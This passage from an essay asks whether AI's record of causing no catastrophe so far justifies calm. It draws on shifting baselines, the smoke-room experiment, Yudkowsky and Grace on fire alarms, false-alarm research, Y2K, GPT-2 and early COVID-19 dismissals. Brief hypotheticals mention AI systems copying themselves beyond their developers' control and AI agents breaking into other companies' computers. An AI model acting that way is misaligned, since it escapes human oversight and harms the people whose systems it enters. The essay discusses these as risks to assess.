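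Even so, they make premise 3 harder to defend, because the systems' capability is one of the most obvious things that could affect the risk, and it is changing quickly. Someone who relies on the clean record can still argue that capability is irrelevant to the risk, or that safeguards are improving at least as fast, but would need separate evidence for either claim.

### The shifting baseline

People can also lose track of how much has already changed. When conditions change gradually, people's sense of what is normal tends to change too. This is called a shifting baseline, and it can make a large change feel like a series of small, unremarkable ones.

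Consider a town whose winters warm by 0.05 degrees a year. After 50 years they are 2.5 degrees warmer than they were at the start. But suppose the residents think of a normal winter as the average of the last five. The middle of that period was three years ago, so the latest winter is only 0.15 degrees warmer than normal. More generally, if conditions change by r each year and people compare the present with the average of the last n years, the change they notice is

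r × (n + 1) ÷ 2.

This formula does not include how long the warming has lasted. Even after 100 years, the latest winter would seem only 0.15 degrees too warm, a difference that normal variation in the weather would easily hide. If people judge the weather this way, they should remark less on mild winters as these become common, even on winters that would have astonished their grandparents.

Something similar could happen with AI. In 2023, when the best model had a time horizon of a few minutes, a person might have said that she would start to worry once AI could do a full day of programming work on its own. By METR's measure, a model reached that point in early 2026, though it could complete only about half of the tasks of that length. But by then she would already have seen models do several hours of work, so a full day may have seemed like a small step. If she always compares the newest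 model with the one before it, she may never feel the alarm she had expected.

Banerjee and colleagues found that people in countries that already had 1,000 or more cases underestimated the growth of the epidemic more than people in countries with fewer than 100, though we might expect them to have learned from what was happening around them. The researchers suggest that people in the badly affected countries had grown tired of being careful, but they offer only indirect evidence for this. People there may instead have come to see large numbers of cases as normal. The result cannot show which explanation is right, because the countries differed in many other ways.

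People can also be right to change their minds about what is alarming. Someone might have believed that a machine able to write a day's worth of software would be dangerous, and then watched such machines work for months without disaster. If she expected trouble at that level of ability, she now has reason to worry less about it. Her mistake would be to worry less only because the ability has become familiar.

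Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people to list which AI abilities would worry them, then returning to the same people once AI systems had some of those abilities. They could remind a random half of what they had written. If the reminder made people more worried, this would suggest that they had forgotten their old standard. If it made no difference and they could explain what had changed their minds, they had probably revised the standard deliberately. The experiments on epidemics cannot show which explanation is right, because none of them asked about AI.

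### Yes-or-no records

The way people record a gradual change also affects whether they can see it. Suppose a town has a ski slope that opens only if the average winter temperature is below freezing. At first, winters average −2 degrees with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, so the slope opens in about 91 per cent of them. After 50 years of warming, winters average 0.5 degrees and the slope opens in about 37 per cent. A resident could easily overlook the rise on a graph of temperatures that vary from year to year, but she would probably notice that the slope now stays closed in most winters.

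Such a record can also make warming look more sudden than it is. The climate does not change abruptly when the typical winter temperature passes zero, but a resident who looked only at whether the slope opened might think that most of the warming had happened in a few years. She would also miss the warming that took place while the slope still opened every year.

The answer to whether AI has caused a catastrophe has been no every year, so AI's clean record shows little about how AI is changing. Questions whose answers have changed show more. By METR's measure, GPT-4 could not complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, but GPT-5 could. GPT-5 could not complete half of those that take eight hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 could. These results show how quickly ability has grown. To judge the danger, a person would have to ask more directly about dangerous abilities and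 safeguards, such as whether a system can copy itself to computers outside its developer's control and whether anyone could stop it.

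## Why warnings are discounted

Warnings can alert people to a growing danger they haven't noticed themselves, and many people have warned about AI. But people who hear a warning can also see that everyone else looks calm, and can remember earlier warnings that came to nothing. Both can make a clean record more reassuring than it should be.

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a vent. Some students were alone, some sat in groups of three, and others sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

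| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 75% |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
| One student and two unconcerned actors | 10% |

According to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, the silent groups did not report the smoke even when it had filled the whole room. A group of three should have been more likely to report it than a student alone, since only one of them had to speak up. If each had behaved like the students who were alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in about 98 per cent of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Eight groups are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large shortfall.

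In a passage quoted by Grace (2021), Latané and Darley report that the students who stayed put had decided there was no fire. They thought the smoke was steam, air-conditioning vapour or artificial smog. Two thought it was a "truth gas" that would make them answer honestly, and this did not bother them. The students did not say that they had been frightened but were too embarrassed to move. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

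Latané and Darley thought that people fail to see an ambiguous sign as dangerous when those around them look relaxed. This can be a sensible way to judge. Suppose a student sitting with two others sees smoke, and thinks it equally likely to come from a fire or to be harmless. She thinks someone judging independently would stay seated 25 per cent of the time if there were a fire, and 80 per cent if there were not. If the other two have each judged independently and stayed seated, her belief in a fire should fall from 50 to about 9 per cent. But if they are only waiting to see what she does, they would stay seated in either case, and her belief should not change.

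A programmer can treat her colleagues' calm about AI as further evidence if it comes from each of them having looked closely at how AI systems behave. But if they are calm because nothing terrible has happened since 2023, she already knew that and would be counting the same record twice.

Groups do sometimes act. A study of video recordings from several countries, quoted by the podcast Skeptoid, found that bystanders usually intervened in real fights and that someone was more likely to help when more people were present. A fight is much easier to recognise than a fire, which may be why bystanders are less influenced by other people's inaction. The signs of danger from AI are more like smoke than a fight, since even specialists disagree about what they mean.

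### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

The best-known use of the experiment in the debate about AI is in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky asks why many people who ignore smoke will leave a building when an alarm rings, even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire. He concludes that people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish. An alarm removes this fear by creating common knowledge. Everyone has heard it and knows that the others have too, so nobody loses face by walking out.

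Yudkowsky predicted that nothing would make everyone agree it was time to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. People would be able to argue about what any AI achievement meant, so anyone who waited for agreement before preparing would wait too long.

He argued that even inventors can misjudge how close they are to succeeding. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

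At a conference, Yudkowsky heard a panel of famous researchers agree that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any. The other said that AI would not reach 80 or 90 per cent on a test of working out what pronouns refer to, on which the best recent result was 50 to 60 per cent. Within a few months, a paper reported up to 70 per cent, which was still below the predicted limit, but over a year of the two-year period remained.

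Yudkowsky took the panel's silence as a sign that they had no real model of future progress and had been saying what was respectable. A kinder explanation is that a two-year forecast can soon embarrass the person who makes it, so an honest expert might hesitate to give one and still have good reasons to think that AGI is far away. But if the panel could not say what was out of reach in two years, it is hard to see how they could be confident about the next several decades.

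Yudkowsky also cited a survey of 352 machine learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One group's combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Other researchers, who were asked about every task instead of every occupation, forecast 44 years. Yudkowsky attributed the difference to social pressure on people who had no real estimate. Readers of his essay suggested that the first group, which had already estimated when several increasingly difficult jobs would be automated, may have chosen a later final date to stay consistent.

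Yudkowsky's main prediction has held up fairly well. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists abilities that people once thought would show AGI was near, including playing chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI has since managed all of them, and none persuaded most people that AGI was imminent. People's standards may have shifted as each ability became familiar, but they also had a good reason to reconsider what those abilities showed. Yudkowsky notes that when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, we learned something about progress in AI, but also that a machine could play chess well without much general intelligence.

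### Grace's reply

Grace agrees that social pressure dampens people's response to danger, but she doubts that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added a ringing alarm, people who sat with actors still stayed in the room. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do. Grace suspects that alarms help mostly by waking people who are asleep, making a noise that nobody wants to sit through, and letting schools and universities order everyone outside.

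People may be able to respond to a danger without one undeniable signal. In Grace's experience, someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, a second person sniffs the air and thinks it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Concern rises or falls as they compare impressions. She thinks societies do much the same. A few scientists worried that certain chemicals were damaging the ozone layer and investigated. In 1976 the United States National Academy of Sciences found strong support for their theory, and several countries then banned the chemicals. Concern about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms also began with a small group, and other scientists opposed that group throughout.

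Grace is not sure that people in the smoke experiment were hiding fear. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people responded less to an emergency when others knew about it too, even though the others could not see what they did. Grace also thinks she would find it hard to leave a silent room if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window, though leaving would not look cowardly. People may just dislike standing out. If that is the main obstacle, it should shrink once a few people have spoken up, because others can then join them.

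What has happened since 2017 fits parts of both accounts. Worry about AI spread without any single event settling the matter, as Grace would expect, and by 2023 prominent scientists such as Hinton and Bengio had signed a public warning about extinction. But people still disagree about whether the danger is real, as Yudkowsky would expect. The more important difference between the two accounts is about time. Gradual persuasion worked for the ozone layer, which was thinning over decades. If AI became dangerous within a year or two, the same process could persuade people too late. Grace concedes that it "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge".

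### Normalcy bias

People can also explain away a warning on their own. Normalcy bias is the tendency to read signs of danger as part of ordinary life and to delay acting on them. Wikipedia's *Normalcy bias*, in a version from 2012, describes it as assuming that a disaster will never occur because one never has. This is nearly the same as inferring that AI will stay harmless because it has been harmless so far. The article adds that people use any ambiguity in a warning to see the situation as less serious.

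Gizmodo's *The Frozen Calm of Normalcy Bias* claims that about 70 per cent of people in a disaster delay acting, 10 to 15 per cent panic, and about as many act appropriately. These numbers call for caution because disasters differ in how much time they allow. People in a burning plane have seconds to act and people in the path of a cyclone may have days, so there is no reason to expect the same share to delay in both.

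People who receive a warning often carry on with what they were doing, or ask others what they think before acting. Researchers call the second response milling. This takes time, but it is a reasonable way to check a doubtful warning, and Gizmodo notes that calm people are easier to direct to safety than frightened ones.

A single bias may not explain the delay. Thompson, Garfin and Silver (2017), in *Evacuation from Natural Disasters*, reviewed 83 papers and found that researchers had proposed a wide variety of predictors of who leaves, including personal circumstances, features of the storm and psychological factors. A man who stays at home during a hurricane may have dismissed the warning. He may also have no car, a sick parent who cannot travel, or a house that has survived worse storms. If we call all of these normalcy bias, the term no longer explains why he stayed.

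To show a bias, researchers would have to compare what people did with what a sensible person would have done with the same information. Suppose that 199 of every 200 fire alarms in an office block are false. An employee who assumes that the next one is false will nearly always be right, but it would still be a mistake to stay at her desk, because she could die in a fire and leaving takes only ten minutes. Much of what people call normalcy bias may be this kind of mistake, in which a person judges the odds fairly well but doesn't consider what happens if she is wrong.

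Normalcy bias also requires a sign of danger that people can play down. Someone who says that AI has done no harm so far is usually pointing to the absence of such signs. The concept applies better when something alarming has already happened and people treat it as routine, for example when AI agents break into another company's computers and people see it as an ordinary software bug.

### Do people ignore bad news?

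Another theory is that people learn less from bad news than from good. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues tested this in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011). They asked people to estimate their own chances of suffering misfortunes such as a serious illness or a robbery. After each estimate, the participants learned how often the misfortune happens to people like them, and later they estimated again. People who had overestimated their risk moved further towards the true average than people who had underestimated it.

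If people treat warnings about AI in the same way, a frightening report would change fewer minds than a reassuring one of equal quality. But Punit Shah and colleagues argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that the underlying finding could be a statistical artefact, because the method can make rational people look biased.

Suppose Maria thinks that 40 per cent of people get a disease. She is fitter than most, so she puts her own risk at 20 per cent, half the average. She then learns that the true average is 30 per cent. This is good news, because the disease is rarer than she thought, and she should lower her estimate to about 15 per cent. But the experimenters compare the 30 per cent with her first answer of 20 and record that she has received bad news. When she lowers her estimate, they conclude that she has ignored the bad news.

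Shah and colleagues showed in simulations that unbiased agents can appear optimistic, and they found no good evidence of real optimism in five experiments of their own. Sharot and Neil Garrett replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017) that the effect survives when researchers correct for these problems. The dispute leaves the theory too uncertain to rely on heavily here. The experiments also gave people an accurate figure for each misfortune, and nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe. Someone who dismisses a stranger's estimate of that risk may be optimistic, or may just doubt that the stranger knows how large it is.

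### Tornadoes and hurricanes

People may stop listening to warnings after many have come to nothing. Researchers call this the false-alarm effect. It resembles the inference from past harmlessness, except that people draw their conclusion from the record of those who give the warnings instead of the record of the danger.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false, even after they allowed for other differences between tornadoes. People there may have stopped taking shelter.

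Joseph Trainor and colleagues surveyed residents for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015). In counties with more false alarms, people were less likely to have protected themselves when a warning came. But people's impressions of how often warnings failed bore little relation to the actual rate. So the effect may be real, but it is hard to attribute to residents counting false alarms and losing trust in warnings.

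Research on hurricanes has found less evidence that false alarms make people discount warnings. South Carolinians spared by Hurricane Bertha, for example, seem to have taken the next storm just as seriously. One reason could be that a hurricane takes days to arrive, so people can follow it on a map. If it turns away at the last moment, they can see why the warning failed without blaming the forecasters. A tornado warning gives people only minutes, and if no tornado hits them, they may never learn how close one came. The hurricane and tornado studies also measured different things, and a single false alarm is a much weaker test than years of them.

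On this reasoning, people may come to discount warnings about AI, as they do tornado warnings, if they hear a vague prediction of doom and then notice only that they are still alive. They may be less likely to do so if they can see what the forecasters expected and why it did not happen, as with hurricane warnings.

A warning can be justified even if it turns out to be a false alarm. Suppose a family loses 1 unit of welfare by going down to its cellar, but avoids losing 50 if a tornado strikes. Going down is worthwhile whenever the chance of a tornado is above 2 per cent. If a forecaster issues warnings only when the chance is 10 per cent, the family should go down every time, even though about nine in ten warnings will be false alarms.

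### The year-2000 bug

Some warnings seem false because people acted on them. In this effect, called the preparedness paradox, precautions avert a threat, which then looks as if it had never been real.

The standard example is the Y2K computer problem. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 00 as 1900. People feared that banks, power grids and early-warning systems for nuclear attack would fail when 2000 began. Programmers worked on the problem for over a decade, and governments spent billions. The United Nations supported a centre that tracked how prepared each country was, and Russia and the United States worked together to prevent a glitch from triggering a nuclear launch. When 1 January 2000 passed quietly, many people decided that the fuss had been for nothing, and some commentators now ask whether fear of AI is the next Y2K.

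Tom cannot tell from the quiet night whether the repairs were necessary. Suppose he thinks the bug was equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If it was dangerous, properly repaired systems would still have had, say, a 95 per cent chance of getting through the night, so their survival should lower his belief in the danger only from 50 to 49 per cent. He can learn much more from systems that nobody repaired. If a dangerous bug would have left them only a 40 per cent chance of getting through, their survival should lower his belief from 50 to 29 per cent.

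Sceptics of the repairs rely on this comparison. Some countries, and many small businesses and schools, did little to prepare and had few serious problems. This is good evidence that some of the money was wasted, especially on checking equipment that hardly used dates. But the countries that prepared least also tended to depend less on computers, and they benefited when software companies elsewhere fixed products that everybody used. Some faults also got through, including a date error that led a Sheffield hospital laboratory to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for a number of pregnant women. Most likely, the problem was real and needed a great deal of repair work, but predictions of social collapse were exaggerated and some organisations did more than they had to.

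The comparison between the Y2K bug and AI works only in part. By late 1999, governments were fairly confident that nothing terrible would happen, because engineers understood the fault and knew how to correct it. Nobody has an agreed method for making a far more capable AI system do what its developers intend. Unlike warnings about AI, warnings about Y2K would also be tested on a fixed date.

People who warn about AI can misuse the paradox, too. If they treat every year without serious harm as proof that precautions worked, a clean record can never show that the precautions were unnecessary. To claim credit for that record, they should be able to name the precaution, explain what it prevented, and point to a case where it was missing and the outcome was worse.

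### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared that people would misuse it, for example to produce misleading news or spam, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. No disaster followed, and people have since cited the episode as proof that warnings about AI are hype.

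The usual defence is that OpenAI was worried about misinformation and other everyday misuse. It did not claim that GPT-2 might end civilisation, so the model's harmlessness is not evidence of whether a far more capable one could. Pausing for a few months to study a new risk is also reasonable, even if the risk turns out to be small.

This defence is sound, but if OpenAI thought serious misuse of GPT-2 was likely, it was probably wrong, and people should trust its next forecast of that kind a little less. It seems doubtful that the staged release prevented such misuse, because the full model was freely available from November 2019 and still caused no great harm that anyone noticed.

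A broader criticism is that people who fear AI keep predicting catastrophe and being wrong. The journalist Kevin Roose has said that they have a crying-wolf problem, because companies keep releasing new systems and the world still exists. Yet people who make this criticism seldom cite a prominent researcher who predicted a catastrophe by a date that has passed. Hinton said in 2023 that AI might become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years. That forecast is about how capable AI will be, not whether it will kill people, and it cannot be proved wrong before 2043.

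People can call for regulation without predicting disaster, though critics often treat such calls as predictions. Someone who wants a speed limit outside a school is not predicting that the next car will hit a child. Still, a proposal can show poor judgement about where danger begins. In 2023 the Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, proposed strict rules for models trained with at least 10²³ calculations, a class it thought could threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. Companies had already released models above that threshold without catastrophe. Thresholds like this give critics some grounds for complaint, although they are not failed predictions.

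People can also fairly complain that Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when he expects the catastrophe. He may be right that nobody can know, but a warning without a date can never turn out to be false, so people can't learn from experience how good a forecaster he is.

### Coffee and nuclear fission

Many people dismiss warnings about AI by pointing to an unrelated fear that proved groundless. Scott Alexander examined this habit on his blog Astral Codex Ten after he came across a long argument that AI will be safe because people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe. He compares this to arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish.

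Alexander tried to find a better argument behind the coffee story. Perhaps it is meant to remind people of other panics that came to nothing, such as the one over violent video games. But such a list, like Andreessen's and LeCun's, leaves out dangers that society took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. For the argument to work, its proponents would have to show that needless panic is more common than misplaced calm, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done this or could.

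How much an example proves also depends on how somebody found it. Alexander imagines a person who says that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. If the speaker went looking for Russian strengths, the tanks are almost no evidence, because any large army is bound to be good at something. They would be slightly better evidence if he had picked one feature of the two armies at random and found Russia ahead. Likewise, everybody already knew that at least one past fear had been groundless, so finding an example is almost no evidence that fears about AI are groundless too.

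Alexander then found that he had reasoned like this himself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. Alexander had thought this a clever warning against overconfidence. But it has the same form as the argument about coffee, because one expert's mistake about fission is weak evidence that other experts are mistaken about AI.

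The objection also applies to Yudkowsky's stories about Wright and Fermi. He chose them because the forecasts failed, and he admits that people also said flight was decades away when it was. The stories support the claim that an expert's feeling that something is far off is weak evidence about when it will arrive, but they can't show that AGI is close. Alexander thinks such examples can at most refute someone who claims absolute certainty, which few people do.

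He ends by saying he still does not understand why people find the argument about coffee convincing. The false-alarm effect may be part of the answer. People who hear about many dangers, most of which fade, may come to distrust warnings in general, so that a story about coffee feels relevant to AI because both began with a warning.

### When a failed warning should count

Listeners are sometimes right to trust people less after a false alarm. How much less depends on how confident those people were. Suppose Ruth warns about a series of separate disasters, and a listener initially sees a 50% chance that her stated odds are correct and a 50% chance that the dangers are all imaginary. The table shows the probability he should give to her odds being correct after none of the disasters has happened.

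| Failed warnings | Ruth gave each disaster a 90% chance | Ruth gave each a 30% chance | Ruth gave each a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 41% | 49% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 14% | 47% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 3% | 45% |

If Ruth said that disaster was almost certain and it didn't happen, she should lose most of her credibility. But if she gave it a 2 per cent chance each time, ten warnings without a disaster are close to what she led people to expect. A listener who remembers only that she "predicted disaster" will lose the same amount of trust in her in both cases.

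Most warnings of an AI catastrophe concern systems more capable than any that exist, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence against them. The warnings will start to look wrong if people build such systems and use them widely without strong safeguards, and nothing terrible happens. It would then be unreasonable for those who gave the warnings to predict the same danger from the next generation of models without explaining what they had got wrong.

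The listener should also ask whether the next warning rests on the same reasoning as the last. OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 rested on a guess about how spammers and propagandists would use a text generator. The fear of losing control of AI rests on claims about how training shapes a system's goals and whether people could correct it. If OpenAI was wrong about GPT-2, that is a reason to check its forecasts of misuse more carefully, but hardly a reason to dismiss warnings about losing control, particularly from people who had nothing to do with GPT-2.

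## The comparison with early dismissals of COVID-19

In early 2020, many experts and politicians dismissed warnings about COVID-19 that turned out to be right. Some writers now say that people who dismiss the risks of AI are making the same mistake. To judge this comparison, we need to know what evidence the people who dismissed COVID-19 had, and whether the lack of past harm reassured them.

### January to March 2020

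On 31 December 2019, health officials in the Chinese city of Wuhan reported a cluster of pneumonia cases. The World Health Organization put itself on an emergency footing the next day. By 5 January there were 59 known cases. At that point, Michael Osterholm, who runs an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, did not expect a pandemic, according to STAT's *As the coronavirus swept over China, some experts were in denial* (2020). He thought China would get the outbreak under control because the world had already contained SARS, a related disease that appeared in 2002 and killed 774 people.

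On 14 January a WHO official said that the virus might be spreading between people to a limited extent, and on 20 January China confirmed that it was. On 23 January a WHO committee could not agree whether the outbreak was an international emergency, but a week later it decided that it was, according to WHO's timeline (2020). By then WHO's *Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) counted 7,818 confirmed cases, 82 of them outside China, and rated the global risk as high. On 10 February the death toll in China reached 908, more than SARS had killed worldwide, according to Firstpost's *Timeline of the coronavirus*. Large outbreaks in Iran and northern Italy came to light later that month. Daily Maverick (2020) reported that the head of WHO spoke of "pandemic potential" on 27 February, and on 11 March WHO called the outbreak a pandemic.

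People confidently dismissed COVID-19 throughout these weeks. The first of the four examples below comes from Vox's *Coronavirus and the Spanish flu* (2020), and the others come from KFF Health News' retrospective *Many US Health Experts Underestimated the Coronavirus … Until It Was Too Late*.

| Date | Dismissal | What people knew that day |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | President Trump: "We have it totally under control" | China had confirmed spread between people, and the United States had a case |
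| 24 January | William Schaffner, professor of preventive medicine: "The risk is trivial" | Over 800 cases and 26 deaths, with each patient infecting about two others |
| 18 February | Podcast by the medical journal JAMA: flu is "More Serious Than Coronavirus in the US" | More deaths in China than SARS had caused worldwide, and 1,716 infected health workers |
| 2 March | Paul Offit, vaccine developer: he could not imagine "even one-tenth of the damage" flu does each year | Large outbreaks in Iran and Italy, and WHO's remark about a pandemic |

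Schaffner was right about the numbers so far. Flu had killed 6,600 Americans that winter and the coronavirus had killed none. But the article that quoted him, KFF Health News' *Something Far Deadlier Than The Wuhan Virus Lurks Near You*, also contained reasons to worry. British researchers estimated that 4,000 people already had the virus. If each of them infects two others, and this happens ten times over, the tenth round alone brings

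4,000 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 4.1 million new infections.

Schaffner could have replied that each SARS patient had infected two to four others, and SARS had still been stopped. The outcome therefore depended largely on whether doctors could find and isolate infected people before they passed the new virus on, which nobody yet knew.

Some statements were true about the present but easy to hear as forecasts. The Dispatch reports that on 28 January Robert Redfield, director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, called the "immediate health risk" to Americans low. In mid-February Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, also described the risk as "relatively low", but when a STAT reporter pressed him, he agreed that there was absolutely a risk of a global pandemic. The statement that AI has caused no catastrophe is also true, and listeners may also hear it as a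 forecast.

Some people did fear the virus. On 3 February, Karlamangla (2020), in *For Americans, flu remains a bigger threat than coronavirus*, described Americans wearing masks on the subway and cancelling trips abroad. Schaffner thought that people were afraid because the virus was new, mysterious and foreign, much as Slovic's research on dread would predict. So some experts who played down the virus were trying to calm people they considered too frightened. These anecdotes do not show how likely most people thought they were to fall ill.

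### How some people got it right

Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins University began writing about the virus on 20 January. Two years earlier he had led a project on the features that allow a virus to cause a pandemic, and the more he learned about this one, the more of those features it seemed to have. It spread easily between people through the respiratory tract and killed an appreciable share of those it infected. Nobody was immune, and there was no vaccine. He concluded that it could not be contained.

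Daniel Lucey of Georgetown University became convinced on the same day, when China revealed that 14 health workers had caught the virus. Osterholm had also changed his mind by then. He told 3M, which makes respirator masks, to expect a pandemic, and the company immediately increased production. At the end of January, the biologist Trevor Bedford published a warning based on the virus's genes, which hold clues to how many times a virus has passed from person to person. According to Defense One's *How the Coronavirus Became an American Catastrophe* (2020), his post should have shaken the nation.

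All four reasoned from what the virus was like and how it was spreading, so it did not matter to them that hardly anyone outside China had died. A person who gives up the inference from past harmlessness has to look for evidence like theirs.

However, journalists picked out these experts after the pandemic had proved them right. Some people warn about every outbreak, and Osterholm's colleagues complained that he was scaring everybody again. To judge how reliable this reasoning is, we would also need to know how often it led people to fear viruses that then died out. Adalja's case is stronger than most because he drew up his list of dangerous features before the virus appeared.

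### Did earlier scares make people complacent?

Adalja thinks 20 years of good luck gave Americans a false sense of security. SARS, bird flu, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika had all done little damage in the United States. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law who admits he underestimated the virus himself, said there had been "a lot of fire alarms with no fire". If they are right, this was a national case of the false-alarm effect.

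Boris Johnson, Britain's prime minister at the time, remembers thinking in much the same way. In January the health secretary, Matt Hancock, told Johnson he was worried about the virus. In *Written Statement of Boris Johnson* (2023), Johnson says he saw "no reason to panic", because he had lived through scares about mad cow disease and bird flu that proved exaggerated. According to HuffPost UK, his former adviser Dominic Cummings told MPs that Johnson had called the virus "the new swine flu".

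People gave most of these explanations after the event, when it was more comfortable to say that history had misled them than that they had not paid attention. But some evidence dates from the time. In early February, City Journal argued that the measures used to control SARS would probably contain the new virus outside China. The article of 24 January noted that only eight Americans had caught SARS and two had tested positive for MERS. In it, Schaffner recognised SARS as a near miss, saying the country had "dodged a bullet", but still thought the next coronavirus posed a trivial risk.

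The argument from SARS relied on its own version of premise 3, that the new virus would behave like the old one. People with SARS or MERS became infectious only once they had symptoms, and they were usually so ill that they went straight to hospital, where doctors could isolate them. The crucial difference was that people with COVID-19 could pass it on while they felt well. Many scientists doubted the first reports of this, partly because it contradicted what they knew about earlier coronaviruses.

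Fauci has defended his colleagues, saying that in January it was "a reasonable assumption" that the virus would turn out like SARS or MERS, and that officials lose credibility if they treat every new germ as a national disaster. The record partly supports him. Pharmaceutical Technology notes that WHO had declared five international emergencies before COVID-19, for swine flu, polio, Zika and two outbreaks of Ebola. Several were terrible for the people affected, but none was a catastrophe for Europe or North America. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, however, five cases are too few to exclude a 45 per cent chance that the sixth would be a catastrophe there. Officials could reasonably hope for another SARS, but the record did not justify calling the risk trivial.

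Scientists at Fauci's own institute did not need to believe that a pandemic was likely in order to prepare for one. They met on 10 January and began work on a vaccine five days later, although they knew that the outbreak might end before anyone needed it.

### Did places hit by SARS act sooner?

If an outbreak that did little harm makes people complacent, a bad one should make them careful. Adalja says Taiwan and South Korea had learned from SARS to test widely, trace contacts and isolate the infected quickly. At a WHO meeting in Geneva in the second week of February, the Canadian virologist Gary Kobinger found the Asian scientists extremely nervous. Several Europeans there, who had been testing and had found nothing, believed the virus would not reach Europe on a large scale.

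At that point there were about 450 cases outside China, up from 82 about two weeks earlier. The number was doubling every five or six days, though it may still have sounded reassuringly small. The epidemiologist Caitlin Rivers told STAT that an outbreak takes time to build up before cases seem to explode. Someone who underestimates exponential growth will easily mistake that early stage for a sign that the virus doesn't spread well.

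Experience of SARS did not always make people careful, though. In a PBS documentary, a man leaving Wuhan in January told a film crew, "We made it through SARS. So this is not a big deal." Wang Linfa, a scientist in Singapore who had helped to discover the SARS virus, said on 27 January that he had a gut feeling there would be no repeat of SARS. Although China had suffered from SARS itself, its authorities forced a Wuhan doctor, Li Wenliang, to sign a statement calling his early warning an illegal rumour. People who came through SARS could remember it as proof that they were in danger or that they could cope, as the experiments on near misses would lead us to expect.

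South Korea may have learned more from MERS than from SARS, because in 2015 one MERS patient infected 82 people at a leading hospital in Seoul. Taiwan and South Korea are also close to China, so their officials had an obvious reason to act quickly, regardless of their experience with past outbreaks. Too few such places exist to separate the effect of experience from the effects of distance, travel and well-prepared laboratories. SARS and MERS plausibly helped, mainly because they led to plans and equipment that were still in place, but the comparison cannot prove it.

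### Other reasons for the calm

Past scares were not the only cause of the dismissals, and in some countries they may not have been the main one.

People had poor information about the outbreak. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* describes gaps in what China told the world in the first weeks and attempts to discipline people who shared news of the outbreak. The United States also failed to look properly for its own cases. According to Scientific American, people often could not get a test unless they had been in hospital with severe symptoms and had recently visited a high-risk area. In mid-February, officials took comfort in having only 13 known cases, but so few people had been tested that the low count was weak evidence that the virus was rare. By the time of the first reported American death, at the end of the month, the country had tested just 472 people.

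Some politicians may have been more worried than they sounded. Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in taped interviews that the virus was "deadly stuff" while he was playing down the danger in public (Popular Science, *Trump downplayed the threat from COVID-19*). Céline Gounder, an infectious disease specialist, said that many experts hesitated to announce the pandemic they had long expected because they were afraid of seeming alarmist. A public dismissal is therefore weak evidence of what the speaker believed, and even weaker evidence that the speaker was biased.

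The UK's governments also put too much trust in their preparations. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, the chair concluded that all four had relied in part on misleading assurances that the country was ready for a pandemic. She called February 2020 "a lost month", but accepted that ministers had worked under extreme pressure and at first without data, as Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports.

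### The essays that compare AI with COVID-19

In a September 2025 essay on trends in AI capability, the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser compared the debate about AI with the first weeks of the pandemic. He thought commentators were looking at the mistakes AI still made and ignoring how quickly it was improving, as people had looked at low case numbers and ignored their growth.

The best-known version came a few months later from Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) asks readers to recall February 2020, three weeks before everything changed, when stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. He believes we are now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. His evidence is his own job, in which he describes an app in plain English, leaves the computer for four hours and comes back to find it built and tested. He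 expects law, finance, medicine and other office work to change in the same way within one to five years.

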